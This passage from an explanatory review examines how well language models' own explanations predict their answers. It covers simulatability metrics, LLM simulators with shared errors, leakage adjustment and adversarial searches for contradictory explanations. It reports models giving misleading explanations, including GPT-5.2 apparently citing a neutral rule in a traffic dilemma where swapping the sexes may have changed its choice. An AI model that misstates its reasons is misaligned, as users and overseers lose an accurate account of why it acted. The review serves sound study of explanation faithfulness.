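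- **Presupposition flip.** GPT-4 adds an "if" clause that changes something the original question took for granted, with the aim of reversing the answer.
- **Lexical substitution.** A synonym or a more general word from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, replaces the key term.
- **Scalar adjustment.** A stronger or weaker word on the same scale replaces a word such as "all" or "always", so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
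- **Contextualization.** One or two supporting facts from the dataset go in front of the question or after it.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 generated the other questions. Their prompt was similar to the one in the 2023 study, but it included only the original question and the yes-or-no answer, not the explanation, so the models could not target the stated reason. Even if explanations add little on these questions, they might add more on questions written using the explanation.

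Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Each row of the table covers 100 questions.

| Source of the questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | +4 |
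| Contextualization | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2 |

The type of question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, accuracy ran from 36% to 82% depending on the type, while explanations never changed it by more than 6 points. Each row has 100 questions, so a 6-point change is six questions, and the ranking of the gains is unreliable. The overall gain of 2 points could also be chance, or the result of seeing the questions a second time. The volunteers' confidence in their predictions rose much more clearly with explanations, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

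Much of the difference between the rows comes from how often the model's answer to the new question differs from its original answer. Hong and Roth found that the answer changed for about half of the model-written questions and presupposition flips, but for only 35–40% of the other edits. Someone who always predicted no change would be right at least 60% of the time on those other edits.

Presupposition flips are also hard because the edit may remove only some of the reasons in the explanation, and a reader can't tell whether the remaining ones are enough for the same answer. For example, GPT-4 was asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It answered "no", and explained that Oscars have a different purpose and shape and that the game would damage them. The edited question supposes that someone has modified the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of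 standard pins, which removes only some of those reasons.

Explanations raised overall accuracy far more when language models acted as the simulators, by about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and about 31 points for GPT-3.5, averaged over all the question types. But these simulators could decline to guess, which overall accuracy counts as an error, while the volunteers always had to choose "yes" or "no". When GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations for the questions that GPT-4 had written, the share of questions on which it guessed rose from 76.8% to 91.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%. Accuracy on the questions where it guessed rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. In most of the other conditions, too, GPT-4.1's accuracy on guessed questions changed by less than 5 points. Explanations mainly made the simulator guess more often, and the consistency score, which leaves out unpredictable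 questions, would reflect very little of that benefit.

Hong and Roth found that no type of question gave the largest gains in every condition, though the edits gave steadier gains than the model-written questions. Small differences between types deserve little weight, because some of the published figures cannot be right. In one lexical-substitution condition, the simulator reportedly guesses on 52.8% of the questions but answers 56.1% of all questions correctly, which is impossible if refusals count as errors.

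Hong and Roth also propose that a question set is more informative if explanations produce a larger gain on it. This criterion makes sense for comparing explanations, since a set on which no explanation helps can't separate good ones from bad. Using it to decide whether explanations help at all would be circular, because researchers would be selecting the questions on which explanations help. Hong and Roth are right to conclude, more broadly, that the design of the questions is part of the evaluation and that researchers should report and justify it.

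### Searching for contradictions

Researchers can also look directly for failures. Camburu and colleagues (2019) built a way to search for inputs that make a model give contradictory explanations.

Their model read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decided whether the premise implied the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. It also gave a reason. The search worked as follows:

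1. The researchers trained a second model to work backwards. Given a premise and an explanation, it wrote a hypothesis that might have led to that explanation.
2. They turned each of the original model's explanations into statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its terms into a different template, so that "a dog is an animal" became "a dog is not an animal".
3. The backwards model wrote a new hypothesis for each contradictory statement.
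4. The original model received the old premise with the new hypothesis. The search succeeded if its new explanation matched one of the contradictory statements word for word.

One premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that a guy is outside in the snow, the model's explanation was that snowboarding is done outside. For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", its explanation was that snowboarding is not done outside.

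Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 540 distinct contradictory pairs. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the pairs are realistic, which is a success rate of about 4.51% of the test items. Because the search required a word-for-word match, it missed any contradiction the model phrased differently.

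In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) made the search faster and more productive. They took antonyms and unrelated nouns from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and used them to write contradictory statements. They also added "not" to sentences, whereas the earlier search only deleted it. On the WT5-base model, the new search found contradictions for 12.88% of the test items in 40 minutes, while the old search took 10 days on the same data and found them for 2.19%.

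The study also produced early evidence that convincing explanations are not necessarily more consistent. On a set of commonsense questions, people rated WT5-base's explanations above those of another model, CAGE, but the search found contradictions more than twice as often for WT5-base (0.95% against 0.42%). But on the premise-and-hypothesis task, the better-rated model contradicted itself less.

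Both studies tested models that are now outdated. Camburu and colleagues attacked a small recurrent network from 2018, and WT5-base has 220 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current systems. The studies' success rates therefore don't indicate how often a 2026 model contradicts itself, but the contrast between searching for failures and sampling questions at random is still useful.

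Random sampling tends to miss rare failures. Camburu and colleagues also looked for contradictions by reading through explanations themselves. They read the first 50 test items, a random 20 of the explanations that mentioned women, and all 16 that mentioned snowboarding, and found none, although the search had turned up contradictions on both subjects. The arithmetic is simple. If a model fails on a share $p$ of the possible questions, the chance that $n$ random questions include at least one failure is

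$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an explanation fails on 1% of related questions, ten randomly chosen questions have about a 10% chance of including at least one failure. Researchers would need about 300 questions to raise that chance to 95%. An explanation can therefore get a perfect consistency score on a handful of questions and still badly mislead someone who asks one on which it fails.

Adversarial search finds such cases but can't estimate how often they occur in ordinary use. Its success rate is the share of starting points from which the search reached at least one contradiction, often after trying many inputs that no user would think of. The rate also depends on the quality of the search. It rose almost sixfold for the same model, WT5-base, when Jang and colleagues improved the attack. So a search that finds no contradictions may just have been too weak to find them.

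## The simulated reader and the noise it adds

The 2023 study by Chen and colleagues defines the consistency score by what human readers would predict. A language model substitutes for those readers because human predictions take a lot of work to collect. Each explanation needs several related questions, and in that study three people judged each question after passing an exam with at least 9 of 11 answers right. The later finetuning paper needed far more predictions. Its seven unseen datasets contain 3,445 test questions. With ten related questions for each, scoring one model before and after finetuning would take a single reader about 69,000 predictions, or more than 1,100 hours at one minute per prediction.

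Replacing the human reader with a language model is valid if this simulator predicts what a careful human would predict from the same explanation. The simulator's occasional mistakes do limited harm if they are equally common for every model being compared and unrelated to the explained model's own mistakes. A simulator can violate either condition and still agree with people most of the time.

### Agreement with human readers

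To check the simulated reader, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave people and a language model the same questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Readers compared | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |

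GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. GPT-3.5 agreed with people less, and on SHP it barely beat chance. GPT-4 also agreed with people more on questions where people agreed more among themselves (correlation of 0.398 over 1,532 questions). The researchers therefore used GPT-4 as the simulator on SHP but kept human readers for StrategyQA.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the simulated reader on SHP, where the check is easiest to pass because human annotators seldom agree with each other. GPT-4's kappa with the annotators was higher than their kappa with each other, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it is less noisy than a person. That may be right, because a consistent reader agrees with each noisy reader more often than two noisy readers agree with each other. But GPT-4 would also get a high kappa if it shared a habit with most of the annotators,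 such as expecting the model being explained to prefer the more detailed reply whatever the explanation says.

For the finetuning paper, Chen and colleagues repeated the check with Anthropic's Claude-2. Six annotators and Claude-2 independently answered 100 related questions covering all seven unseen datasets. Claude-2 agreed with the annotators 73.5% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 73.8%. The researchers then used Claude-2 as the simulator.

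On these questions, Claude-2 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This doesn't show that either read the explanations correctly. Two readers gave different answers in about a quarter of the comparisons, and in each of those at least one had misread the explanation. We also can't tell from equal agreement rates what kind of mistakes the readers made. People might err at random while Claude-2 always errs towards the answer it would itself give to the question, and the two rates could still be the same.

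The sample is also small. With one comparison per question, a rate of 73.5% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.4 points. Six annotators supply more comparisons, but those on the same question are not independent, so the true gap between Claude-2 and a human reader could easily be several points in either direction. Each dataset contributed only about 14 questions on average, too few to show whether Claude-2 reads a particular kind of explanation badly, such as biomedical ones.

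Statisticians have since proposed stricter tests for this decision. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the language model with each human annotator and makes an allowance for the higher cost of people. The model may replace the annotators if it wins at least half of these comparisons. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to data in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels, swaps one for the language model's label, and tests whether agreement within the panel gets worse. In trials with 18 language models and 20 datasets, about 100 items were often enough to reach a conclusion, so the Claude-2 check was not necessarily too small. However, the language models passed in only about half of the setups, and the outcome depended mainly on the task, so a single figure pooled over seven datasets can't show whether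 a model can replace the annotators on each one.

A newer comparison by Hong and Roth was much less favourable. Their language-model judge matched their volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Part of the mismatch may come from the setup, since the volunteers had to choose an answer and the judge could decline. They also give no figure for agreement among the volunteers, so the human predictions may have been noisy. Still, agreement near 60% on a two-way choice is weak support for using the judge in place of people.

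### How random errors shrink a gain

Suppose that every predictable question has a correct reading, meaning the answer that the explanation really implies. Let $p$ be the true consistency, or the share of questions on which the explained model gives that answer, and let $r$ be the probability that the simulator predicts it. With only two possible answers, the prediction and the model's answer match in two cases. Either the simulator reads correctly and the model is consistent, or the simulator misreads and the model is inconsistent, so that both end up on the same wrong answer. If the two kinds of error are independent, the observed score $s$ is

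$$s = pr + (1-p)(1-r) = (1-r) + (2r-1)p$$

Now suppose that training raises the true consistency from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and leaves $r$ unchanged. The term $1-r$ cancels, and the observed gain is

$$s_2 - s_1 = (2r-1)(p_2 - p_1)$$

A perfect simulator ($r = 1$) shows the whole gain, while one that guesses at random ($r = 0.5$) shows none, because every model then scores 50%.

The agreement among the annotators gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Two equally reliable, independent readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement of 73.8% implies

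$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 = 0.738 \;\Rightarrow\; (2r-1)^2 = 0.476 \;\Rightarrow\; r \approx 0.845,\quad 2r-1 \approx 0.69$$

With such a simulator, a model whose true consistency is 80% would score 70.7%, and one at 90% would score 77.6%. The true gain of 10 points would be measured as 6.9 points. An observed gain of 3 points would correspond to a true gain of about 4.3.

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of Claude-2's reliability. They assume that Claude-2 is as reliable as each annotator, that readers make mistakes independently, and that readers had only two answers to choose from. The last assumption is doubtful because the simulator's prompt in the finetuning paper allowed the answer "unknown", for instance when an explanation about fights between herbivores gives no clue about fights between herbivores and carnivores. If the annotators could also answer "unknown", many of their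 disagreements may have been about whether the answer to a question could be predicted. The score leaves out questions that the simulator marks as unknown, so the simulator's yes-or-no predictions could be more than 84.5% reliable.

Some published scores are higher than the illustration allows. Under its assumptions, a perfectly consistent model would score 84.5%, but when Chen and colleagues ran their stability check under 14 settings, 12 of the scores were higher, with a maximum of 88.8%. For SHP, assuming two equally common answers, the same calculation converts the kappas to a reliability of about 0.79 for GPT-4, which gives a ceiling of 79%. The actual SHP scores ranged from 85.2% to 93.0%. Either the simulators were more reliable on the questions that counted toward the scores, or their errors were not independent of the explained model's.

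The shrinkage rule also requires $r$ to be the same before and after training. Finetuning changes how a model writes its explanations, and clearer explanations are easier to read correctly. If true consistency stayed at 80% while $r$ rose from 0.845 to 0.90, the observed score would rise from 70.7% to 74%. That 3.3-point gain is within the range that the finetuning paper reports on unseen datasets. The clearer wording would help readers, but the model would be no more consistent. The effect of training can also depend on the simulator. *Would this change your answer?* found that trained explanations helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones.

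### Errors shared with the explained model

Random errors usually make a gain look smaller, but errors that the simulator shares with the explained model raise the score. In the sparrow example, a simulator that follows "all birds can fly" predicts "yes" for all eight birds, and the score is 75% because the model answers "no" for penguins and ostriches. A simulator that ignores the explanation and uses background knowledge predicts "no" for those two birds, so all eight predictions match and a misleading explanation gets 100%. The two "no" predictions are true of the birds, but they are errors because they don't follow from the explanation, and they occur exactly where the model's answers contradict it.

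Allowing for such cases takes two reliabilities instead of one. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the simulator reads correctly when the explained model is consistent, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so when the model is inconsistent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relationship, which in the notation used here is

$$s = q_1 p + (1-q_0)(1-p)$$

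The earlier formula is the special case $q_1 = q_0 = r$. In the bird example, the simulator that ignores the explanation has $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0$, so $s = 1$ whatever the true consistency is.

If researchers know both reliabilities, they can solve for the true consistency:

$$p = \frac{s + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which scientists first used to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The reliabilities come from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled. For the consistency score, people would decide what each explanation implies on perhaps a few hundred questions, and researchers would compare the simulator's predictions with theirs. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because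 the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the result. Researchers can reuse one calibration set for several models only if the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. It may err at different rates on a finetuned model and its original version, so each needs its own labelled sample.

Evidence that language models make the same mistakes comes mostly from studies of LLM judges, which are language models used to grade answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own developer. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

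On SHP, GPT-4 predicted both its own answers and GPT-3.5's. It scored 6.5 points higher than GPT-3.5 on that task and 5.5 points higher on StrategyQA, where people made the predictions. If predicting itself had given GPT-4 a large advantage, its lead on SHP would probably have exceeded its lead on StrategyQA by more, but the two tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion. The finetuning paper avoided having a model predict itself by using Claude-2 to simulate LLaMA-2, a model from another developer, though Claude-2 had also written the answers in the main training data.

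Using a panel of simulators helps less than its size suggests. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

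Those studies measure errors that judges share with each other or with the models they mark. The consistency score can be affected by errors that the simulator shares with the explained model, and there is some direct evidence of these. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. The classifier got half of the test items wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. Some simulators scored above 70% on several datasets when given only the task and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. To score that high, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

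### Explanation length and other shortcuts

A score that depends on a simulated reader may also rise with features of an explanation unrelated to consistency, such as length. Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between an explanation's length and its consistency score across the seven unseen datasets. The correlations ranged from −0.066 to 0.084 before finetuning and from −0.034 to 0.039 afterwards, and none was statistically significant. Even the largest would account for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

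The check covers only length, so vague or narrow explanations can still score well. The finetuning paper does not report generality, which would help identify them.

The check also doesn't test whether the simulator uses the explanation at all. Poché and colleagues found that explanations changed their simulators' predictions only slightly, and suggest that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another with "scholarship" and "professor". Both methods had an average score of 0.712. In the finetuning paper, Claude-2 was instructed to follow the explanation even where the explanation is wrong, but instructions may not be enough. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told their simulators to imitate the classifier, scores generally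 fell.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" prevents a simulator from simply classifying the text, but it lets an explanation score well by revealing those names. An "explanation" that only named the class behind each label beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control, testing more of the items that the explained model gets wrong, choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve alone, and reporting results for several simulators separately. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may use explanations better.

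A simulator can also repeat the explained model's first answer. If the model tends to give the same answer to related questions, many of these predictions will be correct without any help from the explanation. Hong and Roth measured the share of predictions that repeated GPT-4's first answer when that answer was wrong. On questions written by language models, reading the explanation cut this share by 20 to 30 points. On presupposition flips, where an "if" clause changes an assumption behind the original question, the share changed by at most about 2 points.

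## Subtracting what a reader could guess without the explanation

A simulator can often predict a model's answers from general knowledge or from the model's first answer. The consistency score includes these correct predictions even though the explanation contributed nothing to them. If a simulator predicts 75% of a model's answers correctly without an explanation and 78% with one, the consistency score is 78%, but the explanation added only 3 percentage points.

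Researchers can isolate those 3 points by having the simulator predict every answer twice. In the baseline condition, it receives the original question, the explained model's answer to it and the related question. In the other condition, it also receives the explanation.

### Simulatability gain and NSG

Let $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ be the simulator's accuracy in the two conditions. The simulatability gain is the difference between them:

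$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

Mayne and colleagues divide this by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the simulator is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 points. The largest possible gain was 30 points, because the simulator was wrong 30% of the time without the explanation, so NSG is 10/30, or one third. This means the explanation removed a third of the simulator's mistakes, after subtracting any new ones it caused. A rise from 85% to 90% also gives an NSG of one third, although the gain is only 5 points. In the example of 75% and 78%, NSG is 3/25, or 12%.

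An NSG of 1 means that the simulator made no mistakes with the explanation, 0 means that the explanation gave no net help, and a negative value means that it made the simulator less accurate. NSG is unstable when the baseline is high. If a simulator gets 98 of 100 answers right unaided and 97 with the explanation, the one extra mistake produces an NSG of −0.5.

Subtracting the baseline can turn a high consistency score into a negative gain. In the sparrow example, the model said "yes" for six flying birds and "no" for penguins and ostriches. A reader who knows about birds would probably predict all eight answers unaided. After reading the explanation that all birds can fly, the same reader would get penguins and ostriches wrong. The consistency score is 75%, and subtracting the 100% baseline gives a gain of −25 points.

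The vague explanation "Sparrows have what it takes to fly" also loses its advantage. Its consistency score was 100% because the score leaves out questions that the simulator can't predict. Mayne and colleagues instead had their simulators predict every answer, so an explanation that gives the reader no information has a gain of about zero.

NSG also measures small gains relative to the room for improvement. In the January 2026 study by Hong and Roth, volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, an NSG of about 5%.

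### Explanations that give away the answer

Subtracting a baseline is not enough if the explanation states the answer that the simulator has to predict. This happens mainly when the simulator predicts the answer to the same question that the explanation is about. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a correction for it.

Their simulator was T5-Base, a small language model that they trained to predict another model's answers. It predicted each answer from the question and the explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough, the researchers classed it as leaking. They then calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two results:

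$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1}{2}$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $\hat{y}_i$ is the explained model's answer and $\hat{e}_i$ is its explanation. $\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i]$ is 1 if the simulator predicts the answer correctly from the question and explanation, and 0 otherwise. $\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]$ is defined the same way, except that the simulator sees only the question. The label $k_i$ is 1 for a leaking explanation and 0 for a non-leaking one, and $n_k$ is the number of explanations with label $k$.

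Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 5 points, while the other 10 lower it by 20 points. The ordinary gain is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, or 2.5 points. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (5 − 20)/2, or −7.5 points.

Hase and colleagues kept the leaking explanations because a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. They estimated that human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

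On the sentence task, the simulator predicted one model's answers with 93.72% accuracy when it had the explanations, but the LAS was −15.83 points because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. For human explanations, accuracy was 98.36% and LAS was 4.31 points.

Equal weighting can give a few explanations too much influence. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score. The classification also depends on the simulator. When three of the researchers replaced T5 as the simulator for 600 examples, their judgements of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's, but the correlation for each example's gain was only 0.29.

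Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations. The ratings rose with leakage but did not track LAS, so people seemed to prefer explanations that gave away the answer.

Asking about related questions mostly avoids leakage, since an explanation of one answer doesn't normally state the answer to the next question. Mayne and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline but don't adjust for leakage.

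### Gains across 18 models

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5.

In six of the seven datasets, each question is a record written out in sentences, and the model chooses between two answers. It might predict whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon, or whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

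For the related question, the researchers chose another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. For Moral Machines, they changed the make-up of the two groups. They sampled 1,000 pairs per dataset, or 7,000 in all.

Changing two features at once tests whether an explanation captures how they work together. Using existing records rather than edited ones also avoids implausible cases. When the researchers tried an older editing method, it changed an employee's job to executive but left his salary below $3,000 a month. Keeping the records similar reduces the need for outside facts like the weight of a dollar bill.

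Five language models acted as simulators: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives their average results for eight of the 18 explained models.

| Explained model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
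| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 6.3 | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Subtracting the baseline changes how the models compare. With explanations, simulators predicted Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 3 27B about equally well, but Claude Opus 4.5 was easier to predict without them, so its explanations contributed less.

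Larger models did better in some families. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose with every step in size. In the Gemma 3 family, it doubled between the 1B and 4B models and then levelled off. The proprietary families showed no clear trend, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%) did better than the larger Claude Opus 4.5. More reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and made no clear difference to GPT-5.2.

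Training may matter more than size. Mayne and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3, an open model, saved at different stages of its training. NSG was flat or fell while the model learned from general text, and rose during the later stages that turned it into an assistant. This pattern comes from one model family and may not hold for others.

### How the gain depends on the dataset and the simulator

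Averaged over the 18 models, NSG was 42.8% on Pima Diabetes, a dataset of medical records, but only 6.0% on Moral Machines. On Moral Machines, explanations from the two smallest Qwen 3 models and all four Gemma 3 models made the predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% there, although its average over all seven datasets was 33.7%.

Another test used questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. These results suggest that explanations are less useful on ethical and social questions, but Mayne and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in difficulty and many other ways. A positive average NSG is therefore only weak evidence that explanations will be useful in a particular application.

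The gain from explanations also depends on the simulator. The three open-weight simulators gained 10.9 to 11.9 points, while GPT-5 mini gained 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash 4.8. The last two had less room to improve because their baselines were higher, but this explains only part of the difference. NSG, calculated from the reported accuracies, is about 33–36% for the open-weight simulators and 23–24% for the other two. A stronger reader might gain even less. The simulators largely agreed on which models had the more helpful explanations, so the rankings are more dependable than the size of the gain.

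Part of the gain came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict a different answer too often when a feature changed. When the model's answer had stayed the same, simulators without explanations wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time, depending on the simulator. With explanations, this fell to 12–20%.

An explanation can produce this kind of improvement without accurately describing the model's reasons, because any persuasive argument for the original answer could make a simulator less likely to expect a change.

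### When every simulator was wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators mispredict the model's next answer after reading it. They report rates for ten models, from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%.

If five simulators were each wrong 19% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would all be wrong on only about one pair in 4,000. The actual mistakes must therefore have common causes, which could include a misleading explanation, an assumption that the simulators share, or an erratic answer from the explained model. The definition doesn't distinguish between these causes, because it doesn't require any simulator to have been right before it read the explanation.

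One of these cases is the traffic dilemma described earlier. GPT-5.2 stayed on course when this would kill four men, but swerved after the researchers swapped the men and the women. One group was in the car and the other was crossing on a red signal, but both had the same occupations. GPT-5.2 explained its first choice by writing that staying on course is "generally preferred over swerving" into other people's path. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and cited a principle of "not taking active measures", a phrase that the paper's main text attributes to GPT-5.2. Neither explanation mentioned sex.

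Each model answered each version only once, so the switch doesn't prove that sex decided the answer. On another dilemma with equal deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily". Researchers would have to repeat both versions many times to distinguish a hidden preference from a random choice. The explanation was misleading in either case, because it presented the choice as the result of a rule.

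Across the datasets, highly misleading explanations did not mainly involve protected characteristics. In the income data, they were more common when education or occupation changed, but about equally common whether or not race, sex or age changed. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when the change involved radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to explain how they use relevant features, and that hiding social bias is not the main cause.

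### The limit set by randomness

Even a perfect explanation can't make a model fully predictable if the model gives different answers to the same question. To measure this limit, Mayne and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B the same related questions repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer to each question.

| Explained model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG |
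|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

The explanations produced about 46% of the possible improvement for Qwen 3 32B and 38% for Gemma 3 27B. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall, but less than half of it for either model. The rest could come from incomplete or inaccurate explanations, or from simulators that didn't make full use of them.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

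If any sensible explanation helps the simulator, a positive gain is weak evidence that a model can describe its own decisions. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The simulator still had to predict the original model's next answer.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new, low-paid employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's emphasized her low salary and junior position for her age and education. In the related record, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly when given that model's explanation and incorrectly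 when given the other model's.

Most cases were less clear-cut. The table gives the average NSG for the three top models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

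Self-explanations helped more than another model's explanations in every family, and none of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero. The advantage was roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. But another model's explanations provided 88–95% of the benefit of self-explanations, so most of that benefit comes from information that another capable model could have supplied, such as which features usually matter for heart disease.

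Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that an outside observer lacks. The test supports the narrower claim that a model's explanation is more closely related to its own later answers than another model's explanation is. There are several ways this could happen:

- **Introspection.** The model may have some access to the process that produced its answer, and report on it.
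- **Facts learned in training.** In an online summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that a model might simply have learned about its own behaviour during training.
- **The written reasoning.** A reasoning model can draw on the steps it wrote before answering. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage. So did GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off.
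- **Shared beliefs.** A model that has learned that new employees often leave may use this belief both when it answers and when it writes an explanation. The two would then match even if the model had no access to how it reached the answer.

The swap test doesn't establish the paper's further claim that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. The other models explained their own answers and had not studied those of the target, the model whose answers the simulator was predicting. A stronger test would show an outside model many of the target's answers and then ask it to explain a new one.

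The paper also describes the comparison inconsistently. The main text excludes simulators from the families of both the explained model and the model that wrote the explanation, but the formula in the appendix excludes only the family of the model that wrote the explanation. If the researchers followed the formula, the two conditions used different mixtures of simulators. NSG varies by about 10 points between simulators, so this could affect a difference of 2 or 3 points.

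### Self-explanations compared with feature attributions

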